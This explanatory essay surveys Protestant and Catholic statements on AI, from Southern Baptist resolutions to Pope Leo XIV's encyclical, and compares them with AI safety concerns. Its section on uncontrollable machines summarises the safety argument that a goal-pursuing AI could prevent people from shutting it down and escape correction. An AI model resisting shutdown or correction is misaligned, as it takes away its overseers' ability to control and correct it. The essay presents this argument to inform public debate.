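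A group of Southern Baptist leaders issued the *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026) through Lifeway, the denomination's publishing house. They urged ministers to seek wisdom, oppose deception, act with integrity, protect their members' privacy and treat people as fundamentally distinct from "mere machines". The statement came with survey findings on Protestant churchgoers. When asked whether they were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, 28% disagreed and 11% weren't sure, which leaves about six in ten who were concerned. The question was about what AI might do to the faith, so it doesn't measure how many churchgoers worry about what AI might do to humanity.

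At their state convention in Trussville on 17 and 18 November 2026, Alabama Baptists adopted four resolutions, one of them on AI (The Alabama Baptist, *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions*, 2026). *‘No machine bears the image of God’* (Yaffee, 2026), a title that would also fit the 2019 statement, summed up their message as a reminder that AI is a tool and doesn't take precedence over faith in God or the Bible.

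### The May 2025 letter to President Trump

In May 2025 two evangelical ministers with ties to Donald Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, sent him an open letter. They wanted the country to move fast on AI for medicine and other practical uses, but they opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Moore runs a public relations firm, leads the Congress of Christian Leaders, and served on the evangelical board of Trump's first campaign. Rodriguez is president of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference and pastor of a megachurch in Sacramento. He spoke at Trump's 2017 inauguration.

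TIME and The Christian Post almost certainly covered the same open letter. TIME described it as signed by Moore and Rodriguez, while the Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council* reported on a letter called "Christianity in the Age of AI: An Appeal for Wise Leadership", with about a dozen signers. Both outlets say the letter came out on a Wednesday, shortly after Pope Leo XIV took office. Both also quote the same sentences about uncontrollable machines and the spiritual implications of surpassing human intelligence, and the same claim that "Divine Providence" had made Trump the world's leader. Moore and Rodriguez led the effort and invited other faith leaders to add their names, which would explain the difference in numbers. Those who signed included Doug Clay, head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination, and Tim Clinton, president of the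 American Association of Christian Counselors.

Moore and Rodriguez wrote that creating an intelligence beyond our own raises profound theological and ethical questions, and asked for wisdom in considering them. They did not try to settle what a machine's intelligence would mean for human nature. They also claimed that virtually all religious traditions warn against a world where nobody needs to work, which is too sweeping. Genesis partly supports them, because Adam tends the garden before he disobeys God. But hard toil for food is his punishment afterwards, and a machine that relieved people of it would not obviously go against the story.

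In the letter, Moore and Rodriguez supported winning the AI race as firmly as they warned about control. They wrote that they weren't encouraging the United States to do "anything but win the AI race" and that there was no alternative, but that it must not win at any cost.

Whether these positions conflict depends on which race America is supposed to win. They would be compatible if the race were to build the best medical software, because a country could win it without making anything that escapes human control. But TIME noted that the Trump administration had embraced the idea of a race with China to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do any task better than a human expert. Winning that race would mean building a smarter-than-human machine. Moore and Rodriguez knew that AGI was a prospect, because they wrote of "potential peril" as the world approaches it.

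Their wording leaves a way to reconcile the two principles. They object to machines that nobody knows how to control, so they could accept a superhuman machine once somebody had found a reliable way to control it. On this reading, America should race to AGI and solve the control problem on the way. But suppose an American company is nearly there, has no reliable method of control, and believes a Chinese rival is three months behind. The company should carry on if America has no alternative to winning, but stop if victory must not come at any cost. The president would need to know which principle takes priority, and that is a hard question for anyone who takes both dangers seriously.

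The signers asked Trump for something much milder than their warning. They suggested that he convene an advisory council, or give the job to an existing body, with members drawn from "people of faith, ethicists, and others" whose main motive wasn't commercial. The council would consider what AI should do as well as what it can do, but Trump would not have had to follow its advice.

Moore also argued for winning in an interview with The Christian Post, which shows that the commitment wasn't just meant to please the president. He called himself "both an AI accelerationist and also an AI alarmist". He said America had to move faster than any other country so that it and its allies would "dominate this new age". He listed "uncontrollable machines" among the risks, along with weapons and lost office jobs, but he also warned against repeating the history of nuclear power, which he believed "bad,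 paranoid policy" had halted for 30 years. That comparison would worry AI safety advocates who want a pause.

Yet Moore also wanted the council to be independent of lobbyists and to have a principal goal other than "economic or security dominance". He seems to have imagined most of the government pursuing the race while one body considered the ethics. That can work if the council has the power to stop something, but he compared it to other presidential advisory boards, which generally lack that power.

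The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation that campaigns to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, sent the letter to reporters. TIME treated this as a sign of growing ties between religious groups and AI safety groups. The sentence about smarter-than-human machines sounds more like a safety campaigner than like the Southern Baptists of 2019 or 2023. But the institute may have only distributed the letter, and by 2025 an evangelical leader could have read about that worry in the newspapers. The institute clearly thought the letter helped its cause, even with the passage about winning.

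TIME also pointed out that the letter, though it praised the "AI President", was far from the White House's approach. In it, religious conservatives close to Trump told him publicly that a smarter-than-human AI might escape human control. Several colleagues of David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had dismissed that idea, and Sacks himself had warned that regulation would threaten America's position in the AI race.

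### The National Association of Evangelicals

The National Association of Evangelicals issued a policy statement on AI in early October 2026. In a Wall Street Journal column that Mint republished, Tim Higgins cited the statement as one sign that Christians were starting to influence AI, but he did not describe its contents.

The National Association of Evangelicals was more willing than the Southern Baptist messengers to take sides on particular laws. In a 2025 policy summary, it opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, celebrated a law requiring websites to remove sexual images posted without consent, and called for protections against chatbots that encourage self-harm or addiction. It based these positions on the belief that people are made in God's image. It most wanted to protect children and others already using AI products. The association addressed control of more advanced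 systems only indirectly, by recommending a podcast with Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute.

Walter Kim, the association's president, went further on 23 October 2025, when he, Johnnie Moore and other Christian and Jewish leaders signed a joint statement on AI ethics at a meeting in Rome organised by the American Security Foundation. Christian Daily International reported it under the headline *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. "Human control" can mean different things. A hospital keeps AI under human control if a doctor approves each diagnosis, but that does little about a system capable of deceiving the doctor. The statement's five principles (accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity and the common good) apply most naturally to uses like the hospital's.

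The same coalition met again in Athens in 2026, around the time of the pope's encyclical on AI, and launched an initiative called Moral Compass. According to the National Association of Evangelicals, the initiative will bring religious and technical people together, train leaders, and develop tools for measuring how well AI systems fit ethical and religious values. Measurement would be new for the group, whose members had mostly agreed on principles until then. A company can endorse a principle like "transparency" without changing what it does, but a published test would at least let outsiders see whether its products fail.

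In a Wall Street Journal op-ed that July, *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, Kim (2026) argued that a "pro-human worldview" won't emerge by itself and that "we must shape AI before it shapes us". He isn't hostile to AI and doesn't ask anyone to stop building it. When Higgins asked him why faith groups were paying so much attention to AI, he said it raised the question of what it means to be human, which had also occupied the 2019 signers.

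### The mainline churches

The Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) held a summit on AI in August 2026. Higgins's column mentions it in only one sentence, as it does the evangelical association's October statement. A summit carries less formal weight than a vote of the denomination's General Assembly, so the event is better evidence of Presbyterians' interest in AI than of what they had decided about it.

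Other mainline bodies were at a similar stage. The National Council of Churches brings together 37 denominations with about 30 million members. At its October 2026 meeting in Philadelphia, its board approved statements on religious freedom, a plan to livestream an execution, the crisis in Cuba, and voting rights. The meeting also included a breakfast roundtable on AI. Episcopal News Service's *National Council of Churches adopts 4 statements on range of pressing issues* (2026) reports that the council plans a longer gathering early in 2027 to decide how its members might work together and offer "guidance and guardrails".

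The council's members seem no less interested in politics than evangelicals are, as the other subjects on that list show. They may just have started working on AI later. The Southern Baptists had an office in Washington working on AI from at least 2019, and one active office can account for much of a denomination's record. Jason Thacker, who moderated the panel at the 2019 launch, was writing a book about AI for Christian readers at the time.

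### Preaching about the end times

Official texts are a poor guide to what people hear in church. In autumn 2026, Joseph Hutchinson, the pastor of a Baptist church of about 150 people in Orangeburg, South Carolina, told his congregation that "AI wants to be God". He was preaching on the Book of Revelation and said AI surveillance would add to the powers at work in the book's apocalypse.

Hutchinson told Higgins that his church members had been asking about AI and that it made them more anxious than anything else in his roughly 50 years of preaching, including wars and the economy. Still, he doesn't want AI stopped. He hopes it will produce cures, and he agrees with Trump that America shouldn't slow down and let China get ahead. He said that what he sees coming "doesn't scare me", though he worries for people who aren't ready. He expects the rapture, when many evangelicals believe Christ will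 take the faithful up to heaven, to spare him the disasters that follow.

For somebody with these beliefs, the danger from AI is real, and the right response is to convert people before it arrives. Hutchinson would agree with a campaigner who told him that AI might cause a catastrophe, but he might still not support a law. His sermon shows that even someone whose work involves thinking about the apocalypse can fear AI without supporting efforts to slow it down, though one sermon can't show how common this attitude is.

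Ordinary evangelicals are also uneasy. In a survey of 1,039 of them by Infinity Concepts and Grey Matter Research, 25% viewed AI positively, 38% negatively and 28% neutrally, and about seven in ten thought it dangerous. Outreach Magazine's headline, *Evangelicals View AI with Cautious Optimism, New Study Reveals*, is more positive than these results. More than half expected AI to make workplaces more efficient, so many presumably see it as both useful and dangerous, as Hutchinson does.

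### Qualified welcome

Many church leaders treat AI as another powerful tool. The Lausanne Movement, a worldwide evangelical network concerned with missionary work, has studied what AI could do for communication, teaching and pastoral care. Christian Today's *Evangelicals consider AI’s role in the Great Commission* reports that the movement's researchers concluded that AI is "neither savior nor threat in itself" and that its value depends on how Christians use and govern it. AI safety advocates would dispute part of this conclusion, because they worry about systems that cause harm whatever their users intend.

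Adolphus Lacey, a Baptist pastor in Brooklyn, was more enthusiastic in *The Black Church Writes AI's Next Chapter* (2026). He writes his sermons by hand and then asks ChatGPT where a newcomer to the faith might get lost. It once pointed out that he had assumed everybody knew who the Pharisees were. His main worry is that AI will leave poorer communities behind, as new technologies often have, so he urges other Black pastors to take free training courses and seek a say in how companies build AI.

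Most Protestant pastors have tried AI. The polling firm Barna surveyed 442 of them in December 2025, and only 13% reported not using AI at all. Half used it to explore ideas, and 24% had used it to draft or revise sermons. Lifeway Research surveyed 1,003 Protestant pastors three months earlier and found that only 42% used or experimented with it in ministry. Use can't have doubled in three months, so Barna probably got the higher figure by asking about a list of specific tasks and by surveying pastors online.

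Church members are more relaxed than their pastors about AI taking over religious work, as Barna's figures in Christian Today's *Many churches lack AI policies despite widespread support among pastors, study finds* show:

| Task for AI | Pastors who feel positive | Practising Christians who feel positive |
|---|---|---|
| Creating church programmes | 64% | 73% |
| Interpreting Scripture | 29% | 58% |
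| Writing sermons | 27% | 58% |
| Spiritual counselling | 10% | 47% |

Pastors have a professional interest here, since counselling and preaching are their jobs, but their training also makes them more alert to a bad interpretation. Almost all of them (94%) thought churches should give some guidance on AI, and 79% said their own church had none, formal or informal. Very little from seven years of national statements seems to have reached the average congregation.

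### Christian technology companies

Barna's partner in this research was Gloo, a company that supplies technology to churches and has its own AI division. Gloo's leaders want Christians to build AI as well as use it. Steele Billings, the president of Gloo AI, argues in Christian Daily International's *Abundance or dystopia?* (2026) that Christians must get involved rather than just watch. Gloo has a commercial interest in this view because it sells AI to churches. But the argument has some force, since people who train and test a system have more influence over its behaviour than people who issue statements about it.

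Some of the products make other Christians nervous. *New Jesus avatar joins AI-powered religious app boom* (Rabey, 2026) describes Jesus Interactive, a new entry in a growing business, which offers conversations with an animated Jesus under the slogan "Heaven at your fingertips". Its makers defend the avatar as a "devotional interface" that points people towards Scripture and prayer and makes no theological claim. A user who turns to it in grief may not keep that distinction in mind. The ERLC's handbook warns against letting a machine that speaks as "I" take the place of a person.

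Brad Hill, another Gloo executive, has advised pastors to choose tools that are "aligned to God's word", according to Pathway's *Most pastors wary of AI interpreting Scripture, but still use technology* (2026). He means that a chatbot's answers should agree with the Bible, which is different from what AI researchers mean by alignment. A chatbot could pass Hill's test even if the company that trained the underlying model had no reliable way of controlling it.

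## What has the Vatican said about AI?

In February 2020 a Vatican academy signed an ethics pledge on AI with Microsoft and IBM. Pope Francis spoke about AI to the G7 leaders in 2024, and two Vatican departments published a long philosophical argument about it in January 2025. Pope Leo XIV made it the theme of his first encyclical in May 2026. Francis and the two departments treated AI as a product of human intelligence, not a rival to it, and concluded that people remain responsible for what it does. Francis also asked governments for a treaty on AI and a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. The 2025 text mentions superintelligence and loss of control only briefly.

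### How much authority each document has

Encyclicals are among the Vatican texts to which Catholics owe the most deference. The Second Vatican Council, the assembly of bishops that met from 1962 to 1965, taught that Catholics should accept a pope's authoritative teaching with mind and will even when he isn't speaking infallibly, and popes rarely speak infallibly. An encyclical on a social question mixes moral principles with judgements about the facts, and Catholics have more room to disagree about the facts. For example, a Catholic senator can think that a particular AI law would backfire, but she can't claim the Church's support if she denies that every person has equal dignity.

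A doctrinal note ranks lower. A dicastery, or Vatican department, writes it and the pope approves it. The Vatican's note on AI, *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), is unusual. *AI and the Vatican*, a commentary on it, points out that the doctrinal office usually writes notes to correct errors or defend a truth that people have started to doubt, but that this one has a different purpose. Alexander Filipović, a social ethicist at the University of Vienna, describes it in his own *Antiqua et nova* as a summary of what popes and Vatican officials had already said about AI, combined into an overall draft.

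A papal speech to politicians has even less formal weight, though it may get far more attention. The 2020 pledge isn't church teaching. Companies and governments can sign it, and Catholics aren't required to follow it.

### The Rome Call

The Pontifical Academy for Life, a body of scholars that studies medical and moral questions for the pope, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics on 28 February 2020. Its first signatories, besides the academy, were Microsoft, IBM, the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization and an Italian government minister. They committed to six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy.

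Under these principles, a bank that uses AI to decide on loans should be able to tell a customer why the system turned her down. It should also keep her data safe, check that the system doesn't treat people worse because of their race or sex, and make someone responsible for mistakes. These are reasonable demands on a product already in use, but they have little bearing on whether a laboratory should build a much more powerful system.

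The Rome Call has no inspectors or penalties, so a company's signature shows little more than its stated intentions. In one of the pledge's most specific passages, the signers said they wanted governments to develop new regulation for technologies that pose a high risk to human rights, such as facial recognition.

The Rome Call has been more successful at bringing religions together. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed it in January 2023, and representatives of several Asian religions signed it in Hiroshima in July 2024. Some of them might not have signed a text with more detailed demands.

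### Francis and the G7

Francis went further than the pledge in his message for the World Day of Peace, released in December 2023, by urging nations to adopt a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI. Including development matters because a treaty that covered only use would let companies build whatever they liked.

Six months later, Francis made his case to the leaders of the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, at their summit in southern Italy. White (2024), in *Pope to G7*, noted that he was the first pope to address the group. Francis told the leaders that AI was a "cognitive-industrial revolution". He began the speech, which the Vatican published as *The Pope's G7 Speech on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by praising science and technology as products of the creative powers that God gave to human beings. He called AI both exciting and fearsome.

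Francis's main argument was that a machine can choose between options by applying fixed criteria or statistics, but only a person can decide, because deciding means weighing what matters and taking responsibility for the outcome. His example was a judge who uses software to help determine whether a prisoner can serve his sentence at home. The software might consider the man's offence, his conduct in prison and even his credit rating, and compare him with similar prisoners. But people can change in ways that surprise everyone who thought they knew them, and a system that works from past records is poorly suited to detecting such changes.

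Human judges also rely on past records, and they have prejudices too. Francis didn't show that they predict reoffending better than software, and they may well not. His argument is stronger as a claim about accountability. A prisoner can ask a judge for her reasons and appeal against them, and she is to blame if she has been careless. If she simply copied a score, nobody is to blame in that way.

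He drew his firmest conclusion from this about war, telling the leaders that no machine should ever choose to kill a human being. He asked them to rethink, and eventually ban, lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack.

The rest of his request was less definite, and all seven leaders could have agreed to it without changing any laws. America (2024), a Jesuit magazine, reported his warning that AI must not reinforce the "technocratic paradigm", his name for the habit of treating every question as a technical problem to be solved as efficiently as possible. He thought political leaders had a duty to create the conditions for AI to serve people. Vatican News (2024) reported his view that only "a healthy politics", drawing on many kinds of people and expertise, could cope with AI, and that the aim was to direct human creativity "along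 new channels", not to stifle it.

### What *Antiqua et Nova* teaches about intelligence

Seven months after the pope's speech to G7 leaders, the Vatican's doctrinal and cultural departments published *Antiqua et Nova*. It sets out in full the argument behind the speech's conclusions. News reports concentrated on its calls for oversight and regulation, but a reviewer in the Catholic magazine Commonweal observed that much of it is an extended reflection on what human beings are.

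*Antiqua et Nova* begins with the word "intelligence". It quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who defined the problem of AI in the 1950s as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent if a human did the same (§7). This defines intelligence by performance. *Antiqua et Nova* objects that people then assume the word means the same thing when they apply it to humans, whereas human intelligence belongs to the whole person (§10). A machine passes the Turing test if people can't tell its behaviour from a human's, and the document criticises this test too for judging performance alone, since it rewards the right answer however the machine arrived at it (§11).

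*Antiqua et nova* then describes human intelligence, mostly following the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who called its two sides reason and intellect (§14). Reason works through an argument step by step. Intellect grasps directly that something is true, and without it reasoning would have nowhere to start. For example, a student may use reason to follow every line of a proof and still not see why the theorem holds. If she then suddenly sees why, that is roughly what Aquinas meant by intellect.

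*Antiqua et Nova* also says that human intelligence needs a body, because soul and body make up a single nature (§16) and the human spirit doesn't normally know anything without the body (§17). It adds that people learn with and from one another (§18) and want the truth for its own sake, a desire that it says ultimately leads to God (§§21–23).

They argue that AI has none of this. Most current systems work by statistical inference, finding patterns in large amounts of data and using those patterns to make predictions (§8). These systems remain within a "logical-mathematical framework", and training them is quite different from growing up, with its illnesses, friendships and physical experience (§31). So AI has sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, "but not the ability to think" (§12).

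Much of this argument follows from its definition of thinking. If thinking requires a living body and an openness to God, no computer thinks, and no experiment with computers could show otherwise. A philosopher who believes that thinking consists in processing information the right way will reject the definition and so won't be persuaded. She might add that we judge other people's minds by their behaviour too.

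*Antiqua et Nova* is also not entirely consistent about whether AI's limits are permanent. §31 calls AI "fundamentally confined" to a logical-mathematical framework, which sounds like a claim about any possible AI, but the next paragraph says AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which seems to refer only to the systems of 2025. The document also points out that AI lacks a physical body, but engineers already put AI into robots that see, touch and move. The Vatican could reply that a robot's body is a set of parts and not a living thing with a soul. That reply is coherent, but it relies on theology rather than on anything the robot can't do.

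The argument doesn't require machines to be weak. *Antiqua et Nova* accepts that AI can already surpass people in areas such as data analysis, image recognition and medical diagnosis (§9), and that it can produce solutions its programmers never foresaw (§8). The argument presumably allows for a system that beat every doctor in the world at finding tumours, though on this view the system would not understand what a tumour meant to the person who had it.

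### Dignity, responsibility, work and war

*Antiqua et Nova* warns that people who treat intelligence as the ability to do tasks may come to value one another by what they can do. Like the Southern Baptists' 2023 resolution, it grounds human dignity in God's creation of each person, so an unborn child, a patient in a coma and an old man with dementia have the same dignity as a professor.

On the same account, only a person can be a moral agent, because only a person acts freely and can accept the consequences. So when an AI system causes harm, some human beings must be responsible, from those who designed and ran it to those who used it. *Antiqua et Nova* acknowledges that it can be hard to work out which ones. Engineers often can't reconstruct how a neural network reached its answer, and the designer, the company and the user can each blame the others, so a court could accept that somebody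 is responsible and still not know whom to fine.

*Antiqua et nova* welcomes tools that help people do their jobs but warns that automation can strip workers of their skills and put them under constant surveillance. It repeats Francis's view that society shouldn't aim to have technology replace more and more human labour. The Church, like the evangelicals who signed the 2019 statement, values work for more than its wages, so a generous monthly payment to everyone who lost a job to AI wouldn't fully make up for the loss.

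*Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's 2025 note on AI, supports Francis's proposed ban on lethal autonomous weapons because a machine that can't make moral judgements shouldn't decide who dies. It also warns that remotely operated weapons may make governments more willing to go to war, since they can attack from thousands of miles away without risking their own soldiers.

*The Vatican speaks out*, a summary by the Italian news agency 9colonne, reduces the practical advice to a few prohibitions. People shouldn't regard AI as a person, make a god of it or let it replace human relationships, and should use it "only as a complementary tool to human intelligence". The warning about making a god of AI is a serious one. The Vatican thinks that people who have lost their faith may look to AI for meaning, and that AI could be more tempting than the idols in the Bible because it can answer them.

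### Superintelligence and loss of control

*Antiqua et Nova* mentions superintelligence early on. It says that many researchers hope to build artificial general intelligence and that some expect it to go on to surpass humans (§9). It adds that others fear these possibilities could "eclipse the human person", while still others welcome them. The document calls the possibilities hypothetical and doesn't take a side.

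*Antiqua et Nova* comes closer to the concerns of AI safety advocates when it discusses responsibility. It says that AI systems pursue goals people gave them, but that as the systems learn more independently, people may become less able to control them and make sure they serve human purposes. Some alignment researchers would dispute the claim about goals, because they think training can give a system goals that nobody chose. The 2019 evangelical statement on AI did not discuss the possibility that control could weaken as AI improves.

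*Antiqua et Nova* uses the phrase "existential risk" in its passage on war, where it reports that some AI researchers fear autonomous weapons technology could threaten whole regions or even the survival of humanity. It says this danger deserves serious attention and compares it with the Church's worry, dating from the nuclear age, about weapons that cause uncontrollable destruction.

A Catholic who fears human extinction from AI can cite a Vatican document that the pope approved, but it gives her little help in choosing a policy. The document doesn't call for slowing the development of general AI systems or for holding back a model until its makers can show that it is safe. Its most concrete proposal is a ban on autonomous weapons, which a company could fully obey while building a superintelligence for office work.

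*Antiqua et Nova* denies that machines can think, but it does not dismiss the danger. Its introduction says that AI can make some choices autonomously and adapt to new situations, and that this raises questions of "human safety" (§3).

### Leo XIV's first remarks

The cardinals elected Leo XIV on 8 May 2025, a little over three months after *Antiqua et Nova* came out. He is an American with a degree in mathematics. Two days after his election, he told the cardinals he had taken the name Leo mainly because of Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum* ("Of New Things") responded to the industrial revolution. Leo XIV said the Church now faced another industrial revolution, and that developments in AI posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour.

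Leo mentioned AI when he explained his choice of name and the purpose of his papacy. New popes don't usually refer to a technology when explaining their names. Francis had often spoken about AI, but mainly as one concern among many, after the poor, migrants and the environment.

On 12 May he told journalists that AI had immense potential but required responsibility and discernment to benefit everyone. In a June message to a Rome conference on AI and corporate governance, he called AI above all a tool, asked participants to consider its effects on children's intellectual and spiritual development, and warned them not to confuse access to data with intelligence. That warning summarizes the argument of *Antiqua et Nova*. None of these remarks committed him to a particular policy.

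### *Magnifica Humanitas*

According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), Leo signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. The Vatican released it ten days later. Its title means "magnificent humanity", and according to its subtitle, it is about safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence.

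Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical has 42,000 words in five chapters, according to Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, “Magnifica Humanitas”* (2026). That is roughly three times as long as *Rerum Novarum*. Villanova, where Leo studied, describes his theme as how society must act collectively to preserve human virtues while technology changes quickly. On that view, it would not be enough for each person to use a chatbot sensibly.

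Leo presented the encyclical to the public himself, a task popes usually leave to cardinals. Wikipedia's article on *Magnifica Humanitas* lists Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, among the attendees.

The encyclical gave AI more weight in Catholic teaching. Until May 2026, the fullest Catholic teaching on AI was a departmental note from the last months of Francis's papacy, which a bishop with other priorities could have ignored. Leo made AI the subject of his first encyclical, and commentators often read a pope's first encyclical as his programme.

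Leo's choice of anniversary also shows that he had *Rerum Novarum* in mind as a precedent. In it, Leo XIII defended private property against the socialists. He also insisted, against many employers, that workers had a right to form associations and to earn enough to live on, even if desperation had led them to accept less. He thought the state should step in when workers couldn't protect themselves. He didn't object to factories as such, but he wanted law and custom to adapt to them.

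If AI resembles the factory, this is a good model. Governments let the technology spread, see whom it hurts, and gradually build up protections. Factories killed and injured many people in the meantime, but governments always had time to pass another law. Someone who expects AI to escape human control would say the comparison fails because there might be no later chance to correct the mistake. Nuclear weapons, which inform *Antiqua et Nova*'s discussion of existential risk, may be the better comparison for that danger.

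### Is the teaching too vague?

*Antiqua et Nova* gives very little help to a legislator who has to decide which AI systems a law covers, who tests them, what counts as failing and what happens when one fails. The makers of a cancer detector and the makers of an addictive chatbot could both say on their websites that "AI should serve the human person." The principles of the Rome Call have the same weakness, and Microsoft and IBM didn't have to give up any product to sign it.

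Popes usually answer that writing laws isn't their job. Paul VI wrote in 1971 that Christians in each country should study their own situation and work out what the Church's principles required there. *Rerum Novarum* is an encouraging example. Leo XIII named no figure in it for a living wage, but an American priest, John A. Ryan, took up the idea in a 1906 book and then campaigned for minimum wage laws. However, Ryan's book came 15 years after the encyclical and required his grasp of economics, and AI is changing faster than wages did.

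The charge of vagueness also doesn't apply to everything the Vatican has asked for. One request is for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and one could usually tell whether a government was complying with it. The treaty Francis called for would bind states, though he left its terms to them. The pope can impose rules in Vatican City without persuading anyone, and in January 2025 the city-state brought in its own rules on AI, which prohibit discriminatory uses, among others.

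### Is it too hostile to technology?

Some technologists have the opposite complaint. In November 2025 Leo posted a message urging people who build AI to cultivate moral discernment in their work. Marc Andreessen, a technology venture capitalist who has argued that worries about tech ethics hold back progress, replied with a mocking meme. He deleted it after many people objected.

It was a strange message to mock, because in it Leo also said that technological innovation could be a way of taking part in God's act of creation, which is high praise from a pope. *Antiqua et Nova* likewise encourages science and technology and says that human skill glorifies God (§2). People who want AI development to stop would find little support in either text.

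A better version of the complaint is about the Vatican's advice to use AI only as a complement to human intelligence. A self-driving taxi replaces the driver's judgement altogether, and if it kills fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, that is a strong reason to let it do so. A housebound widower who talks to a chatbot every evening might be better off with a friend, but he may not have one. The Vatican would probably allow the taxi but find the widower a harder case, because it holds that real relationships need two persons and that a machine imitating one may leave him less inclined to look for human company.

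## Where do religious and AI safety concerns agree, and where do they part?

Religious leaders and AI safety advocates want many of the same laws. Both want humans to stay in control of powerful machines, distrust autonomous weapons, and dislike seeing a few companies hold so much power. Their reasons differ, sometimes a lot. Many believers object to the ambition of building something greater than a human being, while many safety advocates would be delighted to have a superintelligence if they could be sure it was safe. Most of these disagreements prevent the two groups from sharing a philosophy but not from supporting the same bill. A few would also divide them over legislation, especially on whether to spread AI technology widely and whether AI systems deserve protection.

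### Uncontrollable machines

Safety advocates argue that a machine pursuing any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The machine doesn't need to be conscious or to hate anyone. A weak system would fail to prevent this, and its engineers would fix the fault. A system that could out-think its engineers might succeed, and then nobody could correct its goals.

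This argument is compatible with the doctrine that God made humans in his image. A Christian who is certain that no machine has a soul can accept every step, and the ministers who wrote to Trump in 2025 about machines "that nobody knows how to control" seem to have done so. After several AI leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, *Experts* (Gina Christian, 2026) reported that two Catholic AI specialists thought the calls worth heeding. The specialists spoke only for themselves, but many safety advocates want a slowdown more than anything else, and the Vatican's 2025 note had not asked for one.

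The two groups often mean different things by "control", though. Religious writers tend to ask who will be accountable for what a machine does, while safety advocates ask whether anyone could stop it. Noreen Herzfeld, a theologian with degrees in computer science, connected the two questions at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Religion and Foreign Policy Webinar*. She argued that if machines make war too fast for human thought and discussion, people will drop out of the decisions and no one will be effectively accountable.

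Herzfeld also asked whose values an "aligned" AI would follow. Many alignment researchers would answer that nobody yet knows how to reliably give a system any values, whether a company's or the Church's. That is a fair reason to work on the technical problem first. But if researchers solve it, her question becomes extremely important, because whoever owns the system will choose its values.

Despite these differences, the two groups can act together today. A law requiring a company to prove that it can shut down its most capable model would suit both, even if one cared mostly about blame and the other about survival.

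### Autonomous weapons

Leo XIV argues in his encyclical that autonomous weapons make war more "feasible" and less subject to human control, according to PPC Land's *Pope Leo XIV's encyclical demands AI be disarmed from power and war*. He compares AI with nuclear arms and wants the world to "disarm" it. Safety advocates also worry that countries racing to build military AI will skip safety tests and hand weapons to systems they don't understand.

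The traditional Christian theory of just war requires, among other things, that war be a last resort, that force be proportionate and that soldiers spare civilians. Herzfeld asked whether a machine would follow such rules. Ron Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thinks it might follow them better than soldiers do, because it wouldn't shoot anyone out of anger or revenge. Robert Latiff, a retired general, expects it to follow them less well than soldiers do.

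Suppose Arkin turned out to be right, and autonomous weapons killed half as many civilians. A consequentialist would have a strong reason to permit them, provided they didn't make wars more common or harder to stop. The Vatican would still object, since it holds that no machine should ever choose to kill a human being. For now most people in both camps favour limits on these weapons, but their agreement depends partly on a factual question that nobody has settled.

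The two sides have already acted together, more or less. When the Pentagon effectively blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its AI for autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance, the company sued. Observer's *The Priest Inside Anthropic's A.I* (2026) reports that Brian Patrick Green of Santa Clara University and other Catholic scholars filed a brief supporting the company and praised its limits as "minimal standards of ethical conduct for technical progress". Anthropic was defending its business as well as a principle, so this isn't quite an alliance between a church and a safety campaign. But the scholars could support the company in court without sharing its views about minds or the future.

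### Concentrated power

Leo wants AI freed from the logic that makes it an instrument of "domination, exclusion or death". Safety advocates also fear that AI could be used for domination. Today a dictator needs soldiers and officials who might refuse his orders, but he would need far fewer of them if machines could do their work.

Religious and AI safety concerns begin to part over the remedy. Pope Leo called for everyone to share in AI's patents, data and technical infrastructure, and Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey welcomed this, according to The Spokesman-Review's *At the epicenter of AI, Pope Leo's warnings are dismissed*. Many safety advocates would hesitate. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, publishing it for anyone to download gives terrorists that help too, and the company can't take it back. Some advocates would rather have a few closely watched laboratories than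 thousands of unwatched ones. A supporter of the Church's position could reasonably reply that a monopoly would favor the same arrangement.

They could compromise by sharing the profits and useful applications while restricting the most dangerous models. But this disagreement could still divide them over a bill, such as one restricting the release of open models.

David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser, objected to both positions. He asked how anyone would stop a government with sweeping power over AI from using it to censor and watch its citizens. A regulator that could halt any training run would hold a lot of power, so to answer him, both groups would have to explain what would limit the regulator, not just say that their intentions are good.

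### Children

Harm to children is probably the subject on which religious groups and AI safety advocates could most easily get a law passed together, and the one where safety advocates would gain least. Pope Leo has warned that AI could damage young people's development and contribute to a "loss of the sense of the human" (Catholic News Agency, *Catholic bioethics expert on AI*, 2025). The National Association of Evangelicals has asked for protection against chatbots that encourage self-harm, and hardly any safety advocate would disagree with either position.

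But a company could obey a strict law on teenagers' chatbots and go on building a system that nobody can control. The law might still help indirectly, by setting up a regulator with staff who know the industry, or by giving campaigners and pastors practice working together. It could also lead legislators to feel that they had dealt with AI.

### Is the wrong in the danger or in the attempt?

Safety advocates usually object to building superintelligence now because it might kill everyone, while a religious believer may think the project would be wrong even if it went well.

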